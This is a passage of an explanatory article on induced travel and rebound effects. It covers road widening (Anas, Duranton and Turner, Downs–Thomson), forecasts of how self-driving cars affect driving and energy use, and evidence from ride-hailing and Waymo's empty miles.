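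Anas calculates what happens when capacity grows by 1%, for two assumptions about how much traffic grows when trips get 1% faster.

| Extra traffic when trips get 1% faster | Traffic | Time per trip | Total time spent driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | +0.66% | −1.35% | −0.67% |
| 0.1% | +0.29% | −2.86% | −2.57% |

These savings are large because they apply to a road so congested that nearly all of the travel time is delay. On a road where traffic equals capacity, delay adds 15% to a trip, and the same formula gives savings of only about 0.4% and 0.5% per trip. Trips still get faster, though. People make the extra trips because travel has become faster, so the extra traffic can use up the time saved but cannot push travel time above its old level, since people would then have no reason to make those trips.

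Anas proves that the result holds in more complicated models, in which people move to the city, wages adjust, workers also drive to shops, or an expressway competes with existing streets. A possible exception is a city where new residents make each other more productive, because people might then travel more due to higher incomes rather than the faster road. Anas considers it far from plausible that this would worsen congestion, because income rises by at most 0.06% for each 1% increase in jobs.

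He supports the claim that people respond weakly by citing a study that found 0.8% more travel in Boston, and 0.4% more in Louisville, for each 1% cut in travel time. In his formula, even with extreme congestion, those figures imply elasticities of driving with respect to capacity of about 0.76 and 0.62. In an earlier version of *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2009) instead estimated that demand for driving is very elastic. Part of the gap may come from what each estimate includes. An estimate that counts only extra trips by a city's current residents would miss driving by new residents and trucks, which together could account for half of the extra interstate traffic.

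Delay can also change while average traffic per lane stays the same. Suppose a city has two equal roads, each carrying exactly its capacity, and delay adds 15% to every trip. If one road carried 40% more than its capacity and the other 40% less, traffic per lane would be the same, but delay would add 41% to the average trip. New lanes that spread traffic more evenly could therefore reduce delay even with an elasticity of 1, and badly placed lanes could increase it. Duranton and Turner's data also average over the whole day, so they cannot show whether the peak gets shorter, one of the benefits Downs expected.

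Anas's theory gives good reason to expect wider roads to reduce delay somewhat. The reduction is probably small on American interstates, where Duranton and Turner found that traffic per lane barely changes once people have had years to respond. Neither the theory nor the data gives much support to the popular claim that wider roads usually make traffic slower.

Anas's models also show how total driving could fall. Suppose 100 commuters live in a suburb 5 kilometers from the center and another 100 live in a suburb 15 kilometers away, so together they drive 2,000 kilometers each morning. If the city widens only the road to the nearer suburb and ten people move there from the farther one, the total falls to 1,900. Twenty new commuters in the nearer suburb would bring it back to 2,000. In a simulation of Chicago, Anas found that 20% more road capacity in the outer suburbs raised driving by only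 2% over 30 years, far less than Duranton and Turner's estimates suggest. A forecast of more driving is safe for a typical interstate expansion in the United States, but a particular road could be an exception.

### Leaving the response out of a forecast

Highway agencies use travel demand models to predict a project's effects, but these models often miss some of the travel it induces. According to a 2025 brief from the University of California, Davis's Center for Emissions Reduction, Resiliency, and Climate Adaptation in Transportation, the evidence for induced travel is strong, but the models' ability to capture it is limited. UC ITS, the University of California's transportation research institute, sees agencies' "rosy projections" for highway expansions as a sign that the models or the environmental reviews often don't fully account for induced travel. Researchers at Davis built an online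 calculator that estimates the extra driving and compared its results with the official analyses of five California projects.

The arithmetic for such an estimate can be simple. Suppose a county has 1,000 lane miles of interstate, on which people drive 5 billion miles a year. A project that adds 20 lane miles increases the total by 2%. With an elasticity of 1, driving also rises by 2%, or about 100 million miles a year. But a single average elasticity will not suit every place. California's transportation department planned a review, *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2025), to adjust the figures for different areas and types of project.

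A hypothetical highway shows when leaving out induced travel changes the sign of a forecast. The highway carries 20% more traffic than its nominal capacity, and the agency expands that capacity by 10%. Travel times follow Anas's formula, and each 1% cut in travel time is assumed to save 0.4% of the fuel burned per kilometer, because cars stop and start less.

| | No response (e = 0) | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
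| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance driven | 0% | +4.9% | +10% |
| Time per trip | −7.5% | −4.1% | 0% |
| Fuel per kilometer | −3.0% | −1.6% | 0% |
| Total fuel | −3.0% | +3.2% | +10% |

An agency that assumes fixed traffic will predict that the project reduces fuel use and therefore emissions. In this example, that prediction has the wrong sign if the elasticity is above about 0.25, which is below the usual range even in the older studies. The agency's prediction that trips will get faster has the right sign for any elasticity below 1, although it exaggerates the benefit. The agency could also get the sign wrong for total driving time, which falls by 7.5% if traffic stays fixed but rises slightly if the elasticity is 0.5.

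### When a wider road slows everyone down

Wider roads can make travel slower if they also make the alternative to driving worse. This is the Downs–Thomson paradox, named after Downs and John Michael Thomson.

Suppose 1,000 people commute by car or train and choose whichever is faster. At first 600 drive and 400 take the train, and both trips take 45 minutes. The city then widens the road by 20%.

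| | Drivers | Train passengers | Time by car | Time by train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 600 | 400 | 45 min | 45 min |
| Wider road, before anyone switches | 600 | 400 | 40 min | 45 min |
| After people switch, with the same train service | 720 | 280 | 45 min | 45 min |
| After the railroad cuts its service | 840 | 160 | 50 min | 50 min |

If the railroad keeps its timetable, people switch to driving until the road is as slow as the train, and the time saving disappears. But the railroad has lost fares, so it runs fewer trains. In this example, every 48 passengers it loses add a minute of waiting, so more people drive. Everyone ends up with a longer trip than before the city widened the road. Anas's argument that the response cannot reverse the saving does not apply here, since people are switching to driving partly because the train is worse, not only because the road is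 faster.

Whether a wider road raises or lowers commuting cost can depend on how the competing service sets its prices. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes commuters who choose between ordinary cars and shared self-driving ones, which cost less per rider when more people use them. If the fare has to cover the average cost, riders who switch to ordinary cars on the wider road push up the fare for those who remain, which drives away more riders and can raise everyone's commuting cost. If the operator charges only the cost of one more ride, or is an unregulated monopoly, a wider road always lowers commuting cost, even though some riders still switch.

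The paradox is probably rare in the United States, because most cities have too few transit passengers for it to matter. According to Brookings, only 4.7% of American commuters used transit in 2000, and only 3.5% did outside New York City. A forecaster would have more reason to worry about it in a city where many people commute by train and the railroad depends on their fares.

### Why AI is harder to study than roads

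Duranton and Turner could compare 228 areas over two decades and use nineteenth-century maps to help separate cause from effect. Researchers who study AI have nothing comparable. The leading AI systems became available in much of the world within a few years, leaving few places without them for comparison. Some firms use AI much more than others, but the firms that expect to gain most are likely to adopt it first, just as governments build roads where they expect traffic. To separate cause from effect, a researcher would need something like a price change or a long outage that affected only some firms, for reasons unrelated to their demand for AI.

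The units are also less stable for AI, because the mix of tasks changes from year to year, whereas a kilometer of driving in 2003 was much like one in 1983. The changes are much larger too. Interstate lanes grew by about 6% a decade, a tiny change compared with the one-year fall in electricity per Gemini prompt. Even an elasticity that is reliable for small changes might not hold for a change of that size, because demand can saturate and new uses can appear.

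## How early models forecast the effects of self-driving cars

Researchers began forecasting how self-driving cars would affect traffic and energy use years before most people could ride in one. They had to consider both rebound and induced travel. A computer can drive using less fuel than a person would. It also lets the driver read or sleep, which makes time in the car less of a burden, so people may travel more, as they do when a road gets faster. Self-driving cars can also travel empty, adding a kind of traffic that highway planners never had to consider.

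### An equation with twelve mechanisms

Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016), in *Help or hindrance?*, estimated how automation could change the energy use of American cars and trucks. They set their scenarios in 2050 and assumed that nearly every vehicle would be automated by then. Their starting point was an identity that transport researchers often use:

emissions = activity × modal share × energy intensity × fuel carbon content

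This is activity times intensity with two more factors, modal share and fuel carbon content. Modal share is the fraction of all travel done by a given means, such as the car, and fuel carbon content is the carbon released per unit of energy. Wadud and colleagues combined activity and modal share into a single figure for distance driven and discussed fuels only qualitatively, so their numerical results are for energy use, which is distance times energy per kilometer.

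They listed twelve mechanisms, marked each with a plus or a minus, and estimated the size of all but one. The ranges below are for cars.

| Mechanism | Part of the equation | Sign | Estimated size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less congestion | Energy per km | − | 2–4% |
| Smoother driving | Energy per km | − | 0–20% |
| Platooning | Energy per km | − | 3–25% |
| Less powerful engines | Energy per km | − | 5–23% |
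| Lighter cars, as crashes become rare | Energy per km | − | 5.5–23% |
| A car of the right size for each trip | Energy per km | − | 21–45% |
| Faster highway driving | Energy per km | + | 7–22% |
| More comforts on board | Energy per km | + | up to 11% |
| Cheaper travel | Distance | + | 4–60% |
| New users, such as the elderly | Distance | + | 2–10% |
| Shared cars instead of private ones | Distance | − | 0–20% |
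| Easier switch to low-carbon fuels | Fuel carbon | − | no estimate |

Most of the estimates come from simple arithmetic. One example is the estimate for platooning, in which cars follow one another closely to reduce air resistance. The low estimate assumes that platooning cuts drag by 20%, that drag accounts for 50% of a car's energy use on the highway, and that highways carry 33% of all driving, which gives a saving of about 3%. The high estimate uses 60%, 75% and 55%, which gives 25%. For new users, the high estimate assumes that everyone over 62 would travel as far by car as people aged 62 do.

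Eight of the twelve signs are minuses, but one large increase can outweigh several small savings, so the count does not determine whether the total rises or falls. Wadud and colleagues combined the mechanisms by turning each into a multiplier. A 20% saving becomes 0.80, a 10% increase becomes 1.10, and the product of all the multipliers gives the new total. In their most favorable scenario, the six savings per kilometer are 25%, 4%, 20%, 23%, 5% and 45%. Adding them would give an impossible saving of more than 100%, whereas multiplying gives a 77% cut in energy per kilometer. Multiplying treats the mechanisms as independent, so that each saving applies in full to whatever energy use the others leave.

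### How cheaper time increases travel

The largest increase in the table comes from cheaper travel, and most of that comes from the driver's time. Wadud and colleagues estimated the full cost of driving a car in 2011 at 71.9 cents per kilometer. The value of the driver's time was the largest part, at 31.1 cents, while wear and ownership accounted for 18.6 cents and fuel for 9.1.

They had no data on how people would value time in a self-driving car. The nearest evidence concerned car passengers, whose time researchers had valued at anything from about the same as a driver's to 40% less. So they assumed that automation would cut the cost of time by 5% if the driver still had to watch the road, and by 50 to 80% at high levels of automation. They then calculated

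new distance = old distance × (old cost / new cost)^e

where e is the elasticity of driving with respect to its full cost. One source they used suggested a long-run elasticity of 1 to 2, and another suggested 2.3.

If the cost of time halves and nothing else changes, the cost per kilometer falls from 71.9 cents to about 56.4. Driving then rises by 28% at an elasticity of 1 and by 63% at an elasticity of 2.

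| Cut in the cost of time | Cost per km | Driving, e = 1 | Driving, e = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 70.3 cents | +2% | +4% |
| 50% | 56.4 cents | +28% | +63% |
| 80% | 47.0 cents | +53% | +134% |

Wadud and colleagues report a range of 4% to about 60% for cheaper travel, which is narrower than the range in this table. They acknowledge that their range would widen if they allowed for uncertainty about the elasticity, and that economists had estimated these elasticities from much smaller changes in cost.

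Fuel savings have a much smaller effect on driving. If a car needs half as much fuel per kilometer, the full cost falls by only 4.6 cents, so at an elasticity of 1 people drive 7% more and still use 47% less energy. Lowering the cost of travel time, by contrast, increases driving without saving any fuel.

### Four scenarios for energy use

Wadud and colleagues combined the mechanisms in four scenarios. Multiplying their published figures for cars gives the first three columns of numbers below. The last column is their own total for road transport, which includes trucks.

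| Scenario | Energy per km (cars) | Distance (cars) | Energy use (cars) | All road energy, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have our cake and eat it too | −77% | +67% | −61% | about −45% |
| Stuck in the middle | −18% | +11% | −9% | −9% |
| Strong responses | −69% | +68% | −49% | roughly unchanged |
| Dystopian nightmare | +32% | +65% | +118% | more than doubled |

In the "Stuck in the middle" scenario, states refuse to allow cars that let the driver stop paying attention. The "Dystopian nightmare" scenario has full automation and faster highways but none of the savings. Wadud and colleagues call it highly unlikely.

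The "Strong responses" total does not match its multipliers. The other three totals roughly fit if cars use about three-quarters of all road energy and trucks use the rest. With the same split, "Strong responses" would reduce energy use by about 30%. The four scenarios would still include both large decreases and a large increase, but "Strong responses", which looks like a neutral middle case, may be another decrease.

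Car travel, unlike energy use, rises in every scenario. Wadud and colleagues describe the increase in the most favorable scenario as slight, although their multipliers imply 67% more driving. Their assumptions make a decrease hard to produce. Shared cars reduce driving by at most 20%, but cars that deliver themselves to customers require full automation. In this model, full automation at least halves the cost of time and so raises driving by at least 28%, which is more than the 25% needed to cancel the reduction from sharing.

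Their model leaves out several responses:

- More driving would increase congestion, which would discourage some of the extra trips but also make cars burn more fuel per kilometer.
- Private cars might drive home empty, or to distant free parking. Wadud and colleagues made no separate estimate of this because they were worried about counting some travel twice.
- People who switch from planes to cars would save aviation fuel.
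- Some researchers think people keep their daily travel time roughly constant, which would limit the growth in driving, though perhaps less so if they can work in the car.

These omissions do not all have the same sign, so it is unclear whether including them would raise or lower the estimates.

### Simulated fleets that serve a fixed number of trips

Other researchers simulated fleets of self-driving taxis, mainly to find out how many cars a city would need. *The Travel and Environmental Implications of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2014) used an agent-based model, which tracks every traveler and car separately. The simulated city, loosely modeled on Austin, Texas, is a ten-mile by ten-mile grid. Every five simulated minutes, the program creates new travelers, sends each one the nearest free car, and moves some idle cars toward places where it predicts demand.

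In the main run, 1,688 shared cars served about 60,500 trips a day, with an average wait of under 20 seconds. Each replaced nearly 12 private cars. But the shared cars drove about 32,000 miles a day without a passenger, which transport researchers call deadheading. This added 10.7% to vehicle miles traveled (VMT), the total distance vehicles drive with or without passengers. The increase fell to 7.3% when the city had twice as many trips, because the next customer was usually closer, and rose to 13.8% when it had a quarter as many.

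The 10.7% that Fagnant and Kockelman labeled "induced travel" does not include any extra trips by people, because they fixed the trips in advance using national survey data. With fixed trips and only one party in each car at a time, the distance driven with passengers could not change, so driving empty could only raise total vehicle miles traveled. Their assumptions therefore determined the direction of the change before they used the model to estimate its size.

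The same assumption makes their energy forecast fragile. They estimated that shared cars would cut energy use by 12% and greenhouse gas emissions by 5.6%, counting manufacturing and parking as well as driving. Much of the saving comes from replacing a mix of sedans, pickups and SUVs with efficient sedans. Under the break-even rule, about 14% more travel would cancel the energy saving and 6% more would cancel the emissions saving. Fagnant and Kockelman state that these results depend on people not making more or longer trips. They also mention that people might drive less, since members of ordinary car-sharing schemes had reduced their driving by 27%.

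In *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Design and Evaluation of Automated Mobility-on-Demand*, Spieser, Treleaven and colleagues estimated how many shared cars it would take to replace all personal transport in Singapore. They scaled up the trips in a survey of about 10,800 households to the whole population. The service would need at least 92,693 cars to stop the queue of customers from growing forever, and 300,000 would keep waits below 15 minutes at the busiest times. Singapore had about 780,000 passenger vehicles in 2011. Spieser and colleagues concluded that total distance driven would rise because cars would travel empty between customers, and warned that a cheap and convenient service might also lead people to travel more.

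Their own cost estimates suggest that this second effect could be large. With the value of time included, a kilometer in Singapore would cost $0.92 in a shared self-driving car and $1.72 in a private car with a human driver. In Wadud and colleagues' formula, a price cut of that size would raise car travel by 87% at an elasticity of 1. The formula is only a rough guide for so large a cut, but the increase is zero in a model with fixed trips.

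The International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015) also assumed that people in Lisbon would make the same trips at the same times as today. In its model, self-driving cars replaced every car and bus trip. The change in the distance driven by cars depended on whether passengers shared rides and whether the city kept its metro.

| | With the metro | Without the metro |
| --- | --- | --- |
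| Shared rides | +6% | +22% |
| One passenger at a time | +44% | +89% |

When only half of the car trips switched to the self-driving fleet, car travel rose by 30 to 91%. Yet with shared rides and the metro, the city needed only about a tenth as many cars as before, so forecasts of fewer cars and of more car travel can both be correct for the same city.

The 6% increase may become a decrease if the count includes buses. The International Transport Forum notes that buses account for 13% of vehicle kilometers in Lisbon, and it removes them in its scenarios. Of every 100 kilometers that vehicles drive today, cars account for about 87. A 6% increase would bring that to about 93, so total VMT would fall by around 7%. In the other scenarios, it would still rise.

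A fleet with fixed trips can reduce driving mainly through shared rides, because one shared journey can replace two separate ones. According to a summary in the research database Urbanism Next, Fagnant later found that shared rides could limit the increase in vehicle miles traveled (VMT) and might turn it into a decrease.

A model that assumes people will take the same trips as today is useful for planning how many cars could serve them, but it is a poor basis for forecasting total travel because it excludes the new trips, longer trips and switches from walking or the train that cheaper travel might cause. Caltrans, California's transportation department, described a simulation of the San Francisco Bay Area as one of only a handful that let people change how often they travel, where they go and how they get there.

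### Chauffeurs in place of self-driving cars

In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tried to observe how people would respond to self-driving cars instead of assuming a response. They gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, a mix of millennials, families and retirees, a free chauffeur for up to 60 hours over seven days. Participants could work or rest while the chauffeur drove, and could send the car on errands without them. The researchers tracked their travel during that week, the week before and the week after.

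Car travel rose by 83% in the experiment, according to Streetsblog SF's *Mobility Experts Discuss Uncertain Future* (2019). It rose most among retirees, who had said beforehand that they did not expect to travel more. This is a reason to distrust forecasts based on asking people how they would use a self-driving car. MacKenzie, one of Wadud's coauthors, called the experiment "delightfully clever" in Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends*.

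*Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021) describes a later, larger experiment in Sacramento, in which 43 households had a chauffeur for one or two weeks. Their VMT rose by 60%, and trips with no household member in the car accounted for over half of the increase. Some households sent the chauffeur on errands, or sent the car home to avoid paying for parking. Overall, the households used every other kind of transport less, and their use of public transit fell the most.

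Under these results, a household that used to drive 100 miles a week would add more than 30 miles with no household member in the car and fewer than 30 with a member on board. The second figure is close to the 28% that Wadud and colleagues' formula gives when the cost of time halves and the elasticity is 1, though this may be a coincidence, since the formula describes changes over many years. Their model mostly leaves out trips without household members, which made up the larger part of the increase in Sacramento.

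The exact percentages are open to doubt. With only 13 participants, one long weekend trip can noticeably change the average, and the budget determined the sample size rather than a statistical calculation. The Bay Area participants were also volunteers who owned cars, and people who volunteer for a week with a chauffeur may have more unmet demand for travel than most.

The subgroup results are even weaker evidence. In Sacramento, VMT rose by 121% in households with retirees and by 137% in those that had driven least before the experiment. Some of the 137% increase is probably a statistical artifact. For example, a household that drove little in the first week because someone was ill would have driven more the next week even without a chauffeur.

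*Driverless Cars And Chauffers* (Mike the Mad Biologist, 2018) quotes a press report that the Bay Area participants paid for fuel and maintenance but not for the driver. Someone who already owns a self-driving car would face similar costs for each extra trip, so the free service is a less serious problem than it may seem. However, the experiment cannot show how many people would buy such a car, or how much people would use a taxi that charges for every mile.

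A short trial can overstate or understate the long-term effects of self-driving cars. The Bay Area researchers warned about the effect of novelty, and a free week gives people a reason to make visits and run errands that they would otherwise have left for later. But one week is too short for anyone to move farther from work because the commute has become more pleasant, or to sell a second car.

The experiments also put too few extra miles on the road to show how far congestion would limit the growth in driving. If everyone in a city drove 60% more, traffic would slow down and discourage some trips. In the delay formula that Anas uses, 60% more traffic on a road already at capacity would make a trip take 72% longer. If automated cars drove closer together and doubled the capacity of each lane, as Wadud and colleagues assume in an appendix, the trip would instead take about 8% less time.

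These objections give little reason to expect that people with their own self-driving cars would drive less. The increases were large, both experiments found them, and a car that runs errands on its own makes extra trips easy. In *How might travelers behave with privately-owned AVs?*, Brenneis (2019) describes the Bay Area result as a potential worst case and points out that shared cars could have very different effects. The experiments provide little evidence about shared cars because each household had its own chauffeur.

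### Which forecasts committed to a direction

The forecasters were much more willing to predict the direction of travel than of energy use.

| Source | Distance driven | Energy use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wadud and colleagues | +11% to +68% (cars) | −45% to more than double |
| Fagnant and Kockelman | +10.7% | −12% |
| Spieser and colleagues | Increase, no figure | No forecast |
| International Transport Forum | +6% to +91% (cars) | No forecast |
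| Chauffeur experiments | +83% and +60% | No forecast |

By 2018, according to *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles*, researchers seemed to agree that self-driving cars would make individuals travel farther by car. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models predicted increases for different reasons. The increases in the fleet simulations came from cars driving without passengers, and the simulations left out how people would respond to self-driving cars. The increases that Wadud and colleagues found came almost entirely from those responses. If both are right, the total increase should be the sum of the two.

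Fagnant and Kockelman predicted a decrease in energy use, but only if people make the same trips. Wadud and colleagues gave a range that included both decreases and increases, and they attached no probabilities to their scenarios. In *The consequences of driverless driving*, a blog post from the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Leiby said, "We're not sure which way it will go". Wadud and colleagues were more definite about partial automation, where the driver still has to pay attention. They thought the energy savings would most likely outweigh a modest increase in driving.

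## How the self-driving forecasts compare with what happened

The growth of ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft was an early test of these forecasts. Their passengers order a car by phone and don't have to own or park one, which is much of what forecasters expected from a shared self-driving fleet. The main difference is that ride-hailing cars have human drivers.

### Ride-hailing and the forecast of less traffic

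*Uber was supposed to help traffic. It didn't* (Ratti and Rossant, 2023) describes a hopeful forecast from the 2010s. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Senseable City Lab, which Ratti directs, calculated that New York could manage with 40% fewer taxis if passengers shared cars, with very little delay to their trips. The lab then worked with Uber on Uber Pool, a cheaper service for people willing to share. Like the early simulations of self-driving fleets, the calculation assumed that people would make the same trips as before.

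*Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) compared weekday traffic in San Francisco in late 2010, when the city had hardly any ride-hailing, with late 2016, when ride-hailing made up 15% of vehicle trips within the city. San Francisco had also gained 158,000 jobs, which would have added traffic anyway. To estimate how much, the researchers ran the city's travel demand model with the population, jobs and roads of 2016. The model reflected travel habits in 2010 and contained no ride-hailing, so its output was an estimate of what traffic would have been in 2016 without it.

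They located the ride-hailing traffic by recording the positions of available cars from the two largest companies for six weeks. A car disappeared from the data when it accepted a passenger and reappeared after the drop-off.

| Change from 2010 to 2016 | Without ride-hailing | With ride-hailing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance driven | +7% | +13% |
| Average speed | −4% | −13% |
| Hours of delay | +22% | +62% |

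In 2016, ride-hailing led to about 5% more distance driven and about 33% more delay than there would have been without it. Delay grew more because many of the extra cars were on streets that were already congested, and because cars that stop for passengers block other traffic. Each pick-up or drop-off on a major street disrupted the curb lane for an estimated 145 seconds. Each ride-hailing car on a street replaced only 0.31 other cars there.

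Uber's representatives suggested that deliveries or tourists might be to blame instead. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that tourism could have added at most 1% to trips within the city, but they had no data on delivery vans. They also found that congestion exceeded the model's prediction on the streets and at the hours with the most ride-hailing. Delivery vans could explain that only if they were busiest in the same places at the same times.

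An older comparison of American cities by Li and others found that congestion fell after Uber arrived. Erhardt and colleagues object that it recorded only whether Uber was present, not how many rides Uber provided, and that averages for a whole metropolitan area can hide what happens downtown. But later monthly data for 44 metropolitan areas, which are also averages, agree with the San Francisco result. Ride-hailing companies entered these areas at different times between 2012 and 2016, so areas with the service can be compared with areas still without it. The companies' arrival lengthened the congested part of the day by 4.5% and made congestion 0.9% more severe. In a larger group of 174 areas, transit ridership fell by 8.9% and car ownership did not change significantly.

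By 2023 Ratti had concluded that the lab's research was technically right but had "not taken into account changes in human behavior". Shared rides were cheap enough to attract people who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus or subway. Ratti and Rossant cite an estimate that Uber Pool added 2.6 miles of travel for every mile of personal driving it removed.

The San Francisco results cover ride-hailing as a whole, so they are weak evidence about pooling in particular. Shared rides made up only 13 to 20% of ride-hailing in the other places for which Erhardt and colleagues had figures. Pooling might still reduce traffic if nearly everyone shared rides, as simulations assume, but the prediction that a company could bring that about by offering shared rides failed.

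### How far Waymo's cars drive empty

Waymo started a full-time commercial robotaxi service in San Francisco in August 2023 and later expanded to Los Angeles. California requires robotaxi companies to report how far their cars drive with and without passengers. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up Waymo's reports through December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. The cars had a passenger on board for 53.6% of those miles.

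| | August 2023 | Whole period | Late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of miles with a passenger | 36% | 53.6% | 55–57% |
| Empty miles per trip | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Vehicle miles per mile with a passenger | 2.8 | 1.87 | about 1.8 |

Most of the improvement came early, and the share of miles driven with a passenger has stayed at 55 to 57% since mid-2025. As Waymo added cars and customers, the nearest free car was usually closer, so the share of miles driven to pick-ups slowly fell. The share driven while waiting for a request went up and down without a trend.

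Waymo's empty miles per trip fell by 45%, but its number of trips grew by an average of 15% a month, so its total empty mileage rose many times over. Waymo was also expanding into new areas and admitting people from its waiting list, so the rise doesn't show that greater efficiency caused the increase.

Fagnant and Kockelman's simulation correctly predicted that self-driving cars would add empty driving, but it greatly underestimated how much. In the simulation, empty driving added 10.7% to the distance driven with passengers, or about half a mile per trip. For Waymo, it adds 87%. Waymo's sparser demand could explain part of the gap, but much sparser demand in the simulation raised the figure only to 13.8%. Another likely reason is that the simulated cars mostly stood still between passengers, while Waymo's cars often keep moving.

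Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, argues that models overestimate how much driving self-driving cars will cause, partly because they assume that people will travel more when travel is easier. He points out that the empty share of Waymo's miles has fallen from about 63% to 44%. But an empty share of 44% adds 79% to the distance driven with passengers, so Fagnant and Kockelman's model underestimated empty driving. Riggs may be right about the assumed increase in people's travel, but we can't test that with Waymo's mileage reports.

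### Why empty miles do not settle the direction

A robotaxi that drives 1.87 miles for each mile with a passenger may raise or lower total traffic, depending on how the passenger would otherwise have traveled. The table assumes the trip would have been the same length either way.

| What the rider would otherwise have done | Vehicle miles avoided | Net change per mile with a passenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
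| Taken a bus, walked or stayed at home | 0 | +1.87 |
| Driven a private car | 1.00 | +0.87 |
| Used ride-hailing with 40% empty miles | 1.67 | +0.20 |
| Used ride-hailing with 50% empty miles | 2.00 | −0.13 |

Replacing a private car trip with a robotaxi trip therefore increases the driving needed by 87%, and replacing a ride in an Uber that drives 40% of its miles empty increases it by about 12%. Replacing a bus trip adds the whole robotaxi trip, because the bus would run with or without one more passenger. Only the last row shows a decrease.

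Estimates of how much ride-hailing cars drive empty vary enough to matter here. Abdelhalim cites research that puts the share above 40%, while Erhardt and colleagues cite about 20% for San Francisco and 50% for New York. These figures may also exclude drivers' trips to work. About 70% of San Francisco's ride-hailing drivers lived outside the city, and they would not have made those trips if the cars had driven themselves.

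Robotaxis could also reduce driving if people sold their cars. Perez, a policy manager at Waymo, told a conference that the company wants to be "an alternative for personal car usage", according to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Means Way Mo’ Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026). Suppose a household that drives 100 miles a week sells its car, rides 40 miles a week in robotaxis and walks or takes the bus for the rest. At Waymo's average occupancy, the robotaxis drive 75 miles to provide those rides, including the miles they drive empty, so the traffic the household causes falls by a quarter. It would rise if the household rode more than about 54 miles a week.

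Ride-hailing companies also hoped to replace private cars. In San Francisco, though, the average household had 1.08 cars in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016.

### What robotaxi riders would otherwise have done

No published survey seems to cover how robotaxi riders would have traveled without the service. The closest substitute is a University of California, Davis, survey of ride-hailing users from 2018 and 2019. According to Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024), 47% of their trips replaced transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, and almost 6% would not have happened at all. In earlier surveys collected by Erhardt and colleagues, 43 to 61% of trips would otherwise have been made by transit, walking or cycling, or not made at all.

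If robotaxi riders are similar, and the remaining 47% of trips would have been in private cars, each mile with a passenger adds about 1.4 vehicle miles (1.87 minus 0.47). The increase would be smaller if many riders would otherwise have called an Uber.

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) gives some evidence that they would not. The analysts used emailed receipts to follow established Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. They compared 268 people who started using Waymo's own app in late 2025 with 9,493 who never used it.

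| Change from early 2025 to early 2026 | Started using Waymo | Never used Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber trips | −13.8% | −13.2% |
| All Uber, Lyft and Waymo trips | +11.0% | about −12% |

If Waymo rides had mostly replaced Uber rides, Uber trips should have fallen faster among people who started using Waymo than in the comparison group. They fell at almost the same rate, which suggests that many Waymo rides were extra trips or replaced something other than Uber. But people may try a new taxi service because they need more rides, for example after moving or selling a car, in which case their total would have risen even without Waymo. The people who started using Waymo were also unusually heavy Uber users.

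Uber has told investors that self-driving cars expand the market for rides, and that its business has grown quickly in Austin and Atlanta, where its app offers Waymo cars. It has a reason to say so, since investors worry that Waymo will take its customers. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* found more demand in walkable areas with many jobs and a mix of land uses. Riders there are more likely to have had the option of walking or taking a bus, which hints that some robotaxi rides replace those trips. None of this evidence shows what share of robotaxi rides replace rides in other taxis, but it seems unlikely that all of them do.

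### The argument over New York

In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans warned that robotaxis would increase traffic in New York. They calculated that Waymo's cars in California drove 1.71 miles for each mile with a passenger, while New York's Uber and Lyft cars drove 1.49, according to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*. At those rates, replacing Uber and Lyft cars with Waymo's would increase the driving needed for the same rides by about 15%.

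Limited parking could make the increase larger. The researchers estimated that Waymo's cars in California are parked for 58% of the time they wait between rides, and parking that much would be hard in New York. If the cars could park for only 33% of that time, empty miles would rise by 37%. The cars would then drive about 1.97 miles for each mile with a passenger, 32% more than New York's present fleet.

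A Waymo spokesman replied in Streetsblog NYC that the company's empty driving is falling. He added that Waymo would not replace the whole fleet, since it has about 3,500 cars nationwide and New York has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. The second point affects the size of the effect but not its direction. The researchers estimated that 2,000 robotaxis in New York would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day if no other taxi trips disappeared.

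A policy manager at Waymo made a stronger argument in Streetsblog USA. Empty driving depends on how close together customers are, and New York is much denser than the places where Waymo operates in California. Waymo also pays for every empty mile, whereas Uber leaves that cost to its drivers. At Waymo's request, researchers at two University of California campuses modeled robotaxis that wait at the curb, and empty miles in the model fell by more than 60%.

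To match New York's current fleet, Waymo would have to cut its empty miles from 0.71 to 0.49 per mile with a passenger, or by 31%. It could plausibly do this, since doubling the number of trips cut empty driving by about a third in Fagnant and Kockelman's simulation. A 60% cut is less likely, because the modelers probably compared parked cars with cars that keep driving, and California's Waymos already park for much of their waiting time. Replacing Uber rides with robotaxis could therefore raise or lower traffic in New York, and the city's decisions about curb space may determine which. Robotaxi rides that replace subway trips would add traffic either way.

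### Fewer crashes per mile and per trip

Wadud and colleagues expected automation to make crashes rare, and the evidence so far supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on nearly 50 million miles through 2024.

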